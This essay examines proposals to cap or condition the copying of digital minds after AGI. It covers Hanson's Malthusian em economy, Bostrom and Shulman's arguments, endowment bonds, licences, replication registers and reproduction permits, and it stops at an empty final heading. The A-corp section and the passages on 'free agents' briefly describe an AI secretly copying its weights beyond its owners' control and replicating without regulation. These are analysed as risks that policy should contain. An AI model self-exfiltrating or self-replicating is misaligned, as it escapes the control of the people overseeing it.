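# Limiting the copying and creation of minds after AGI to keep the population bounded

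## Why minds that can be copied might need a population limit

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software and may have interests of its own. It could be an AI, or an emulation made by scanning a human brain and reproducing its workings in a computer. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any present AI system has interests. Suppose such minds exist after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do). Their owners, or the minds themselves, could then copy them about as fast as factories make computers. Since the 1990s, a few economists and philosophers have argued that a population able to grow this way would grow faster than any economy supporting it, and some of them conclude that governments would have to limit it. The most direct limit is a population cap, a legal ceiling on how many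 minds may exist or on the total resources they may use.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes one way to make an emulation. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software then rebuilds a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a large enough computer runs the map using models of how those parts behave. Copying an emulation is much easier than making the first one. A copy is a new running instance that starts from the stored state of an existing digital mind. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), which uses "upload", the usual word for an emulation at the time, points out that the two minds are identical at that moment. They then diverge as their experiences differ. A copy starts with the original's skills, so a copy of a trained lawyer needs no legal training. A lineage is a mind together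 with all the copies and descendants that come from it.

### The two brakes on human numbers

According to Bostrom, human populations grow slowly partly because of biology. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes roughly 15 years to reach sexual maturity. People also don't want very many children. In rich countries, couples often have far fewer than they could support, even where welfare programmes would keep any number alive. With population growth limited in these two ways, the world economy has long grown faster than the world's population, so average income has risen.

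Software minds don't need years to mature, as humans do. Bostrom estimates that a population of emulations could double in days or less. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the pace depends on hardware, and that manufacturers can keep building machines for new minds as long as the output of those minds covers the manufacturing cost.

The limited wish for offspring would also stop holding growth down, though this is less obvious. Running on a computer doesn't make a mind want copies of itself, and Hanson conceded that emulations might value copies less than people value children. But this reluctance is not a reliable limit, for two reasons. First, a firm that needs workers can pay for copies without any parental feeling. Second, the average attitude matters little when the exceptions multiply quickly. If a thousand minds refuse to be copied and one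 doubles its lineage every month, after ten months that lineage has 1,024 members and is the majority. This is selection, the process by which traits that lead their bearers to leave more copies or descendants become more common.

### How copying drives wages down

The economic argument is Malthusian. Thomas Malthus held that when wages rise, workers raise more surviving children, until the extra labour brings wages back down. Hanson's 1994 version uses the example of an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about being copied. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a year of her work sells for 100,000 dollars and that the hardware, power and cooling for one copy cost 10,000. That 10,000 is her subsistence cost, the least income that keeps one mind running.

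1. A lender offers to pay for a copy. The copy can repay the loan out of the 90,000 dollars between her earnings and her running cost, so if she would find such a life worth living, the original agrees.
2. The copy sells contract law too. With more of it on the market, the price drops a little.
3. At 50,000 dollars a copy still earns more than she costs, and at 20,000 she still does. Lenders keep lending and the lineage keeps growing.
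4. Copying stops when a new copy would earn no more than the lowest income that any capable lawyer in the market will accept. If some will accept bare running costs, that is about 10,000 dollars.

A biological lawyer who needs 30,000 dollars a year for food and rent leaves the profession well before the last step. The same happens in other trades, because lenders can also finance copies who intend to learn a new job. The economy reaches a Malthusian equilibrium, in which population has grown until average income is close to the cost of subsistence.

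Hanson's argument requires only a few lineages willing to make copies, but enough that they can't agree to keep wages up. He allows that the process could stop early if almost no capable emulation thought copies were worth making at the going wage. He doesn't expect this, because lenders would copy the minds that find copying worthwhile at the lowest wages.

Economic growth postpones the fall in average income only if output grows faster than the population. Suppose output doubles every year, which would be far faster than any economy has managed, and population doubles every month, which is slow by Bostrom's standard. After a year there are 4,096 times as many minds and twice the output, so the average share falls to 1/2,048 of its starting value, and an average income of $100,000 becomes about $49. If output doubles every *a* months and population every *b* months, the average share after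 *t* months is 2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*) of its starting value, which shrinks whenever *b* is smaller than *a*. Even if output doubled every three weeks, a population that doubled every two weeks would reduce the average share about 400-fold in a year.

In practice, the growth in the example couldn't continue to the end, because minds need hardware, hardware is part of economic output, and a mind that can't cover its running costs stops running. The arithmetic shows how quickly a comfortable population could fall to subsistence. After that, the population grows only as fast as the economy.

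### Hanson's emulation economy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), which forecasts an economy run by emulations, or "ems", gives the fullest picture of a world without a limit. Once engineers have scanned about a thousand people and found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and utilities. In his forecast, ems work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, most wages go to the thousand most productive lineages, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Most ems at any time are "spurs", copies that do a short task and then retire or end. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), he says that all humans would quickly have to retire but would be collectively rich, and that the whole era might last only a year or two. He advises people to move their assets away from wages in advance,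 because collective wealth wouldn't help those who own nothing.

Hanson says he is describing this world, not advocating it, but he thinks it compares well with ours. An em on subsistence wages is poor in that it has little left after paying for its hardware, but it need not feel hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and it can spend its leisure in very comfortable virtual surroundings. A very large number of minds would find their lives worth living. They would also have agreed to be copied. In the 1994 essay, Hanson likens minds that would rather be many poorer copies than one richer self to parents who take on the expense of children.

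Hanson's own mechanism weakens the appeal to consent. If wages select for the minds that accept the worst terms, nearly all minds would accept their terms whether or not those terms were decent. Their contentment might be real, but it isn't independent evidence that the terms are decent. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make the related point in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs when an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

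Spurs also make a cap harder to draft, because a limit on how many minds run at once doesn't limit how many begin and end. One slot filled with consecutive three-hour spurs would hold 2,920 minds in a year. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure toward such turnover even for longer-lived minds, since an owner can delete an "obsolete" one and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware.

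### Why a guaranteed income needs a limit

Bostrom's 2004 paper makes the standard objection to the natural remedy for subsistence wages, which is for the state to top them up. A programme that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income while permitting unlimited reproduction "would very quickly go bankrupt", even with very rapid economic growth.

Suppose the guarantee costs 1 per cent of output on the day it begins, with the growth rates from the earlier example. After seven months it costs about 85 per cent of output, and before the end of the eighth month it costs more than all output. The guarantee also removes the only thing that would have stopped the copying, because the state now supports copies that can't earn enough to support themselves. Shulman and Bostrom call the resulting claims on public money "effectively insatiable".

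A government could avoid bankruptcy by fixing the total it pays out, say at a tenth of output, and dividing it equally. But each payment would shrink to 1/2,048 of its original value within the year, so the payments would no longer guarantee anyone an adequate minimum. Paying only biological humans would also keep the government solvent, but it would abandon the digital minds, which is hard to defend if their interests count. Keeping a guarantee both adequate and universal requires controlling how fast the number of recipients grows.

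Bostrom and Shulman give three reasons to regulate AI reproduction. One is that it might threaten a universal safety net in the short run, whereas biological reproduction might do so in the very long run. Another is that if somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy has to regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. The third is the welfare of the minds themselves. Parents usually love their children, but a firm or state that makes minds for profit or power may feel nothing for them, and could create minds whose design or treatment gives them bad lives.

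These reasons don't all support the same kind of rule. A rule to protect the welfare of new minds would set conditions for creating each one, and it would allow a trillion minds if they were all treated well. Different voting rules could deal with the elections problem without limiting the population. Only the safety net argument is directly about population size, and even that depends on how fast the population grows relative to revenue, so a slowly rising quota might work as well as a fixed ceiling.

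Any such rule would have to work even if some people, groups or states tried to create more minds than it allowed. Bostrom concluded that lasting control over this kind of evolution would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, though not necessarily a world government.

### What the case assumes, and who rejects it

The case for a limit depends on digital minds being possible, on at least some of them counting morally, and on resources being finite. Bostrom and Shulman accept that software, including a sufficiently faithful brain emulation, could be conscious, though they offer all their propositions as tentative. They reject the views of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block on this point.

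The assumption that resources are finite is the safest of these. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain new resources at a rate proportional only to the square of the time elapsed, because it collects them at the surface of a growing sphere. Unrestrained copying makes a population grow exponentially, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of time.

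In a review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called the Malthusian model "a colossal failure" for biological humans but agreed that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. He disagreed with Hanson about moral status. In a later exchange on Econlib, he complained that Hanson tacitly treats ems as just as human as anyone else and writes almost nothing about the lives of biological people. If Caplan is right that the moral status of ems needs an argument, so does the duty to support new copies. The effect on human wages would remain even without that duty. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues for the title's claim without appealing to machine welfare.

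Barnett acknowledges the objection that two centuries of automation have raised average wages, and that most economists expect automation to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how wages could rise under early automation and still fall later. In the model, while machines do only the few jobs that suit them best, they make human labour more valuable, and wages rise with computer productivity. Once machines can do most jobs, they mainly replace people, and wages can fall. The historical record therefore can't settle whether wages will keep rising, because machines did only a minority of the work throughout that period.

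Hanson accepts nearly every step of the Malthusian argument but still opposes a ban on copying. He argues that total wealth would rise, so nearly everyone could gain if people held shares in the new economy. A ban in one country would mostly delay the change until another country allowed copying. If voters insist on action, he would have politicians tax emulations and copies and compensate the losers. He concedes in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich.

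Others doubt the forecast. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post replying to Hanson, opens with six ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence, and warns against calling any far-future outcome inevitable merely because one can't think of an alternative. Hanson's order of events also now looks less plausible. *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability, but AI has since advanced much faster than brain scanning. This weakens the book's portrait of human-like workers more than the copying argument, which applies to any software that can do a paid job.

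### How many digital minds by 2050

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2025), Shiller, of the research group Rethink Priorities, projects how many digital minds will exist in 2050. Shiller counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. Adding up the projections for each type of product, such as virtual friends, game characters and office workers, gives a median of 1.34 billion, a mean of 12.1 billion and a high estimate of 91.3 billion. The high estimate is the sum of the products' 97.5th percentiles, so it assumes they all reach their upper limits at once. The report's abstract gives only "hundreds of millions" by 2050, which is below the report's median.

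The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much computing power a mind needs. Under Shiller's moderate scenario for chip production, giving 0.01 per cent of the world's AI computing power to digital minds would support about 2.3 billion of them in 2050 if each needed only as much as a small language model from 2023. If each needed as much as a human brain, which a common estimate puts at 10^15 operations per second, the same chips would support about 3 million. People can also disagree about how to count minds. One model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred people's virtual friends, and Shiller counts that as a hundred minds. A cap defined by computing power would avoid that dispute, which is a fair reason to prefer one.

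Shiller expects demand to be the main limit on numbers, since people want only so many virtual friends and chips should be plentiful. That holds for minds that companies build to serve customers. The model leaves out reproduction by "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own goals, though Shiller notes that without regulation some might reproduce and become very numerous. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of expert forecasts, also includes the view that runaway growth would be likely if digital minds could self-replicate, although shortage of capital, the cost of monitoring and developers' restraint might slow it. At Shiller's median estimate, the population would not reach a cap of ten billion minds before 2050, whereas the descendants of a single free agent would reach it in under three years if their number doubled every month.

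## Setting conditions on each copy: bonds and licences

A government could slow the growth of digital minds by attaching conditions to the creation of each one, without setting a total number. Governments already attach conditions when people adopt a child or open a pharmacy. For digital minds, the government might require an endowment bond, which is money or resources that a creator must set aside for a new mind before making it. Or it might require a copy licence, which is legal permission to make a particular copy or kind of mind, granted if the creator meets stated conditions.

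The idea of a bond comes from a thought experiment by Shulman and Bostrom in which people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Some would make far more children than they could support, and societies would probably respond by restricting reproduction, perhaps with a fixed quota of permits or by requiring prospective parents to post a bond "adequate to meet the needs of offspring". Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans with that ability, it may be acceptable for digital minds, which really would be able to reproduce that quickly.

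### How large the bond must be

Shulman and Bostrom give no figures, but the amount needed is easy to calculate. If a mind costs *c* a year to run, a fund that pays for it for ever without shrinking must earn *c* every year. If safe investments return *r* a year after inflation, the fund must hold *c*/*r*. At 5 per cent, a mind that costs 1,000 dollars a year needs a fund of 20,000 dollars.

That sum covers an indefinite life. Eighteen years of support, roughly what the law expects of human parents, would cost about 11,700 dollars, and supporting a three-hour spur would cost 34 cents. If creators could choose the term, they would have a financial incentive to make short-lived minds. Shulman and Bostrom worry about such minds because they would be psychologically mature and capable of very long lives, yet would die young unless somebody subsidised them. A bond for an indefinite life provides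 that subsidy in advance.

The law would also have to specify a running speed for the new mind. Hanson estimates that running an emulation twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, so a creator could otherwise roughly halve the bond by promising to run the mind at half speed.

### Why a bond does not bound the population

A bond keeps new minds from depending on public money, which answers the argument that a limit is needed to protect the safety net. But it doesn't cap the population. Once the bond covers a mind's living costs, the mind can save its whole wage, *w*, to endow copies. Each copy needs a bond of *c*/*r*, where *c* is the annual cost of subsistence and *r* is the interest rate, so each mind can endow *rw*/*c* copies a year, and the population grows at that rate. If wages equal the cost of subsistence, the growth rate is *r*. At 5 per cent, the population doubles about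 every 14 years.

A lineage of copies grows faster while wages are high. Hanson's contract lawyer, with a wage of 100,000 dollars and running costs of 10,000, would need a 200,000-dollar bond for each copy. She could save that in two years, so her lineage would grow by 50 per cent a year. If competition among the copies cut the wage to 20,000, growth would slow to 10 per cent.

| Safe return | Bond for a mind costing 1,000 dollars a year | Yearly growth if it earns 1,000 | Yearly growth if it earns 10,000 |
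|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50,000 | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000% |

Creators could also borrow the money for the bond, which would make it much less effective at slowing copying. Suppose a lender puts up the 20,000 dollars at 5 per cent. The interest is 1,000 dollars a year, the same as the copy's running costs. The bond covers those costs and the copy's wage goes to the lender, so the loan is worth making whenever the copy can earn 1,000 dollars a year. Copying would stop at the same wage without a bond. The bond raises that threshold only if lenders charge more than the safe return. At 10 per cent interest, the copy would have to earn 2,000 dollars. The bond still protects the copy if wages collapse, because the copy keeps running and the lender takes the loss. A legislature that wanted the bond to slow copying as well as insure the copies would have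 to require creators to pay it from their own savings.

Even a borrowed bond needs real assets behind it. A trillion dollars of safe investments returning 5 per cent could support at most 50 million minds at 1,000 dollars a year each. So a bond ties the population to the economy's wealth, and the population can grow as that wealth grows.

### What happens when returns and costs change

The last row of the table is worrying because the bond is smallest in a boom, when hardware for new minds is also likely to be multiplying fastest. If the economy doubled every year, safe investments might return about 100 per cent a year, and the bond would shrink to one year's running costs. If the economy doubled every month, a bond of 83 dollars would be enough.

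Bonds set during a boom can also fail when it ends. If returns fell from 100 to 5 per cent, a 1,000-dollar bond would yield 50 dollars a year instead of 1,000. Spending the capital as well would keep the mind running for about a year. Every mind endowed in the boom would run short at the same time, so they couldn't insure one another, and the state would have to support them or let them stop. A regulator could prevent this by assuming a cautious long-run return. At 1 per cent, the bond for the same mind would be 100,000 dollars, a hundred times what the boom seemed to require, and creators would have a strong incentive to lobby for a smaller bond.

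For any given return, growth slows only if *c* rises or *w* falls. Running costs rise when energy, land or chips become scarce. If they doubled, the bond for a new mind would double too, but existing bonds would cover only half of what existing minds need. If costs rise by a fraction *g* each year, the bond has to be *c*/(*r* − *g*), which is about 33,300 dollars with a 5 per cent return and costs rising by 2 per cent a year. If costs rise as fast as the return, no finite bond is enough. If they fall by 20 per cent a year, 4,000 dollars is enough. Shulman and Bostrom note that computing has become enormously cheaper, and expect natural resources to become the limiting factor later. A bond calculated for falling costs would run out once resources became the limit. Holding part of the bond as title to a power supply, instead of as money, would protect the mind from some of the rise in costs.

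Wages could fall below subsistence cost, because minds with paid-up bonds don't need wages to survive. At a wage of 200 dollars a year, a mind would have to save for a century to fund one copy's bond, so the population would grow by only 1 per cent a year. The minds would still be secure, but biological workers would be competing with rivals whose living costs somebody had already paid.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a separate condition requiring anyone who copies themselves to share their voting power with the copies. A lineage of 1,024 copies would then share one vote, and nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

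### Copies that start with nothing

A proposal about legal liability would also create a weaker financial restraint. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run. The AIs have no legal identity outside it, so only the A-corp can hold property, and an AI that copies itself has to give up some of the A-corp's assets to run the copy. They argue that this would discourage an AI from secretly copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, outside its owners' control. Without money to pay for computing, the stolen weights would sit unused, "like DNA in a test tube".

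The strength of the restraint depends on what the AI wants. Arbel and colleagues contrast an AI that wants users to get help, from itself or from any copy, with one that wants to be the helper. The first can share its assets with an exact copy without any loss to its aims, while the second would see the copy as a competitor. Neither would have much reason to hold back from copying itself if a copy earned more than it cost. There is also no minimum share of assets that a copy must receive, so it could start with only enough to cover one day's running costs.

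### Whose permission a copy should need

Licences can set non-financial conditions, starting with consent. The mind to be copied, the owner of the software and the state might each have a veto.

Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying, along with imprisonment and murder, among the wrongs that someone could commit unseen inside a computer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments consider banning attempts to simulate living people without their consent. A bill from the British lawmaker Chi Onwurah would set a similar rule for much cruder replicas. It would require companies to get explicit consent before using personal data to model someone's behaviour, personality or preferences, the journalist Howse reported in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (2026). Howse judged the bill unlikely to pass without government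 support.

Such rules protect a person from the first copy. After that, either mind could agree to be copied again. If the original refuses and the copy accepts, a rule that requires consent only from the mind being copied will let the lineage grow through its most willing members. The lineage could instead hold the right to consent jointly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or reputation. But if the lineage decided by majority vote, the members who copied themselves most would soon have the majority.

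A company that has spent heavily on training a mind can't recover the money if each instance is free to sell copies of itself, so Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict such sales. That would give the company control over another being's reproduction. And since the company profits from copying, its consent to a copy doesn't protect the new mind.

The state would still have to ask what kind of life the copy will have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes minimum design standards under which a sentient digital mind could express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its circumstances, though it might still have to stay. Bostrom and Shulman concentrate on how the life turns out. They say that an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it, and that creators should avoid making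 minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. They would also prefer new minds whose wishes don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population, especially if the new minds will be powerful.

All this assumes that creators know when they need a licence. *Futures with Digital Minds* raises the possibility that companies will create large numbers of digital minds in the first few years without realising that they are minds. Nobody can yet test for consciousness, so to catch such cases the law would have to define its threshold by things an inspector can observe, such as a system's size and abilities.

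### LaFollette's case for licensing parents

The best-known argument for licensing the creation of people concerns human parents. In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) started from the reasons for licensing drivers and doctors. He argued that the state ought to require a licence for an activity if it can seriously harm others, takes some competence to do safely, and there is a moderately reliable way to test for that competence. Raising children easily meets the first two conditions. By his figures, American parents at the time physically abused or neglected more than half a million children a year.

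LaFollette wanted the test to exclude only very bad parents, those likely to abuse or neglect a child. He doubted that anyone could pick out the best ones. He treated the right to have children as conditional, like the right to drive. One objection is that the test would punish people who had harmed nobody. LaFollette replied that people refused a licence to drive or practise surgery have usually harmed nobody either. Refused parents would keep all their other liberties, and they could take counselling and apply again.

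The evidence that such a test could work was thin. LaFollette cited a short questionnaire from Nashville General Hospital that put 20 per cent of the people interviewed in a risk group. A year later, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest. At that ratio, only 50 to 56 per cent of the breakdowns happened in the risk group. A licensing office using the questionnaire would have turned away a fifth of all parents and missed nearly half of the cases it wanted to prevent.

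His other evidence was adoption, where applicants already face a stricter investigation than the one he proposed. He calculated that biological parents abused children at five times the rate of adoptive parents. But some of that gap must come from who applies, and he says that people who want to adopt are less likely than biological parents to mistreat a child. He would accept something milder than a ban, such as tax advantages for licensed parents and closer supervision of the others, if it protected children equally well. Thirty years later, in *Licensing parents revisited*, LaFollette (2010) still found it odd that so many people support licensing professionals but categorically reject licensing parents.

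Parts of the argument are stronger for digital minds. LaFollette held that a test can be less accurate when the possible harm is great and the restriction is light. A company refused permission to run another thousand workers loses only profit, whereas a refused parent may lose something central to their life. Prediction should also be easier, because an inspector can interview the existing mind, which the copy will start out identical to, and check how the creator treated earlier copies. Refusing the licence before the copy starts running also avoids having to take a child away from a parent.

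The standard of a "very bad" life is harder to apply, because it relies on what everyone knows about children. People can tell that a beaten child is being harmed, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that what is good for an AI may be very different from what is good for a human. One mistaken approval could also cover a million copies.

Above all, a welfare test sets no limit on the number of minds. If every applicant can show that the new mind will live well, the office has to approve every application. Slow processing might hold numbers down for a while, since a thousand inspectors who each decided one case a day would approve at most 365,000 minds a year. But the inspectors could also be digital minds, which would remove the delay.

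### Rules written before the copying starts

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent scheme. Organisations would set their replication policy in advance, because AI agents copy themselves too quickly for anyone to consider each case. Legislation would require each kind of agent to be on a public register. Subject to that minimum requirement, the organisation would state whether an agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times, for how many generations and on which computers. It could also set a spending limit and an expiry date. Software would check each replication against the policy before allowing it, and record the copy in the register under the agent that made it. Withdrawing an agent's authority would also withdraw the authority of all its descendants.

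Small permissions add up quickly under such a policy. An agent that may make ten copies, each with the same permission, to a depth of three generations, can have 1,110 descendants. Blycha and colleagues therefore add ceilings for the whole group. But each organisation sets its own ceilings, so they don't limit the total across organisations. The scheme is meant to establish who is responsible for what an agent does. Its replication rules don't address a copy's welfare, and they require the organisation to decommission the copy when its task is done.

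The rules can make a named person liable for unregistered copies, and registered businesses would refuse to deal with them. Blycha and colleagues concede that somebody could still run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on hardware outside the system. Enforcers would have to find those copies.

*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) compares 627 clauses written by AI agents with national constitutions and digital-rights law, and identifies one as extreme by both standards. The clause would let an agent spend at most 2 per cent of its daily computing allocation on self-replication. Anything beyond "routine maintenance" would need the approval of 70 per cent of the agents designated as "resource-stewards". The 2 per cent cap would be a weak limit by itself. If making a copy took a full day's allocation, and each copy then received its own allocation, numbers could still grow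 about 1,400-fold in a year. Most of the restraint would have to come from the agents serving as stewards.

### Why people would steal skilled minds

Every condition on lawful copying makes unlawful copying more profitable. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected the incentives for piracy to be unprecedented even without bonds. Most businesses spend a modest share of their budgets on software, but emulations would do nearly all the work, so their labour would be a far larger share of costs than any program is today.

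A thief who copied the lawyer's stored state onto 1,000 computers would spend 10 million dollars a year running them and could earn up to 100 million, until the extra supply lowered the fee. An honest competitor would also have to post bonds of 200 million dollars.

The original developer needs protection because skill would be expensive to produce but almost free to copy. Shulman imagines developers trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of one mind, keeping the best and deleting the rest. To recover the cost, the developer has to keep the result scarce, because if the improved mind copied itself freely, its wage would soon fall to subsistence and little of the gain would go to whoever paid for the research. Shulman thinks patents and copyrights could help, but enforcing them against a mind would be very difficult, both ethically and practically.

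Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, because it harms the stolen copy as well as the owner's income. They add that much of a state's wealth might consist of such minds, and that the state could lose it in a single act of piracy.

### How a superorganism could restrain itself

Shulman thought that some groups of related copies could limit their own numbers without any law. He called these groups superorganisms, meaning that their members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could refrain from excess copying to maximize its profit.

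Suppose each additional lawyer lowers the yearly fee by 10 dollars, starting from 100,000. Copies who each act in their own interest will keep multiplying until there are 9,000 of them, when the fee equals the running cost of 10,000 dollars and nobody makes a profit. A group acting as one would stop at 4,500, with a fee of 55,000 dollars and a total profit of about 200 million dollars a year. This limit holds only if no member wants to break it, and a member who secretly made one more copy could gain about 45,000 dollars a year.

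For this reason the group would have to keep its members' values from drifting. Shulman's method is to test one mind exhaustively, save its state, and run copies of that state for short periods before deleting them and starting new ones. Members would have to accept deletion. He suggests that some people might already be willing to, because they regard losing one copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards thinking that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a replica elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He notes that the question was about a person's successor and didn't cover other copies living at the same time.

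This restraint lasts only while it is profitable. If a rival lineage has equally good lawyers, a group that limits its own copying will lose customers to it. The group also has no reason to stay out of other trades. Shulman expects competition to push wages to subsistence, and superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market because they use hardware more productively. A superorganism might therefore keep lawyers scarce even when the population as a whole is at the Malthusian limit.

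### Contracts agreed before creation

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that emulations would not need this degree of loyalty. In his view, property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains at less cost. He proposes that a copy accept the terms of its life before it is made. It would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He compares this to farmers in the past, who starved if their land did not yield enough.

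If a copy costs 10,000 dollars a year to run and starts with 5,000, its savings will last five years if it earns 9,000 a year and six months if it earns nothing. A bond would have kept it running in either case. Hanson's contract makes copying cheap for the creator by leaving the risk with the copy, so it does nothing to hold the population below the Malthusian limit. Its merit is that it settles in advance that the state will not pay. The government would have to keep to that even when millions of minds ran out of money together. If it gave in even once, it would create the open-ended guarantee that Bostrom warned about.

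Hanson makes a good case that loyalty has drawbacks. Copies that specialise in different tasks may have no way of merging what they learn, so a lineage that keeps reverting to one saved state would innovate less. Evolution has long shaped people to work in loyal teams, and he suspects that making minds even more loyal would weaken something else, perhaps mental agility. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and extending those rights to members of the same lineage would add little expense. He concedes that his contracts would select for minds that peacefully accept them, though he expects much less selection than superorganisms would require.

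The copy does not exist when the contract is made, so the original agrees on its behalf. The original's agreement counts as the copy's because the two are identical at the moment of copying. This is reasonable for an exact copy at first, but after five years of separate life, the copy may no longer accept terms it remembers agreeing to.

### When someone has engineered the consent

A creator could avoid that trouble by making minds that never object. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use an AI capable of informed consent for work it hasn't consented to, but that consent isn't enough if somebody engineered the AI to give it. They also describe minds with preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. A mind that cared about nothing else would approve of any contract, and it would pass a licensing test based only on whether it was glad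 to be alive.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the ethics of such design in a different setting, where engineers give new minds a lasting respect for human rights and privileges. They consider the objection that detailed control over a descendant's inclinations is wrong in itself when it bypasses the descendant's own will. Many people would object on these grounds to parents who genetically engineered an obedient child. Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, programmers have no neutral default, since any AI they build will have some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences. Second, a digital mind might hold the chosen preference without inner conflict, whereas an engineered child might have to suppress other wishes.

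The first reply is much weaker for emulations, which do have a default, the person whose brain was scanned. Editing an emulation until it accepts deletion overrides someone's existing wishes. Even for an AI designed from scratch, the lack of a default doesn't make every choice of preferences acceptable. An AI designed to respect other people's property is still free to live well, whereas designing it to prefer death when its money runs out mainly saves its creator the cost of a bond.

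Bostrom and Shulman mention a safeguard for altered minds that a licensing office could adopt. Earlier saved states of a mind would observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. An emulation edited to accept Hanson's terms would therefore need the agreement of its unedited version. This safeguard cannot be applied to a mind designed to be content from the beginning, because it has no earlier version to consult.

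## Sharing out a fixed number of reproduction permits

To hold the population to a definite size, a government has to ration new minds. It can't know how many minds there will be under a bond or a welfare test, because a bond can get smaller in a boom and a welfare test allows every mind that will live well. It could instead issue a fixed quota of reproduction permits, each entitling its holder to create one new mind. Before setting the quota, it has to decide what counts as one mind.

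### What the quota should count

Counting the minds that are running at any moment is the obvious choice, and it fits elections, where each mind might otherwise have a vote, but it is easy to evade. One slot can hold thousands of three-hour spurs in a year. A firm could also run 1,000 minds in turn on one slot, for just under nine hours a year each, and an inspector would only ever find one running.

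If each act of creation used up a permit, spurs would become very expensive. But minds need to be able to restart from a saved state after a hardware failure. If restarts needed no permit, the firm could delete a worker every three hours and restart it from the same saved state, which would amount to using spurs without permits. The regulator would have to check that each restart followed a real failure.

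Counting minds also ignores their speed and size. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years in each calendar year but still count as one. A very large mind might also contain others. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI could create morally significant beings inside its own thoughts, where a census would miss them.

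The quota could instead count subjective years, the time a mind experiences. Shulman and Bostrom consider this the correct measure of how much well-being someone gains from a longer life. An allowance of ten billion subjective years per calendar year would cover ten billion minds at human speed or ten million at a thousand times that speed. Spurs would no longer escape the quota, since a year filled with their short lives still counts as one year. But the quota would allow far more slow minds. A trillion minds at a hundredth of human speed would fit into the same allowance, and paused minds would use none of it. Subjective years are also hard to measure for an AI designed from scratch. An emulation's speed can be compared with that of the brain it came from, but such an AI has no original, so its owner could always claim that it thinks slowly.

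Permits are hardest to evade when they are measured in computing power and energy. Anyone who wants more, faster or larger minds needs more of both, and an inspector can meter electricity without deciding what a mind is. The economist Herman Daly (1974) made a similar argument about pollution in *The Economics of the Steady State*, which proposed an economy with a constant population and a constant stock of goods. He wanted governments to limit the resources that enter the economy instead of taxing the waste that leaves it, because physical control is easier at the input end.

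However, a resource budget doesn't limit the number of minds. If the energy needed to run one mind halved every two years, a fixed power supply would support 32 times as many minds after ten years and 1,024 times as many after twenty. A budget measured in computing operations would keep better chips from increasing the number of minds, but better software or smaller minds could still increase it. In Shiller's projection, the same chips could run hundreds of times as many small minds as brain-sized ones.

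How much this matters depends on the reason for the limit. A resource budget protects the safety net quite well. If the state guarantees each mind its running costs, the total bill can't exceed the cost of the resources in the budget, however many minds share them. An equal cash payment to everyone would still shrink as numbers grew. A resource budget doesn't protect elections, because the problem there is the number of minds, which the budget doesn't limit.

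Biological people would need a separate allowance. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio, one human would use as much of a shared energy budget as 120 digital minds, and it would be hard to argue against giving that energy to the digital minds.

A government could combine the two kinds of limit by setting a total power budget and a minimum supply for each running mind. With 100 gigawatts in total and a minimum of 10 watts, at most ten billion minds could run at once. Inspectors would again have to decide what counts as one mind, but mistakes would do less harm, because an owner who passed off ten minds as one would get no extra power for them.

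### How many births a cap allows

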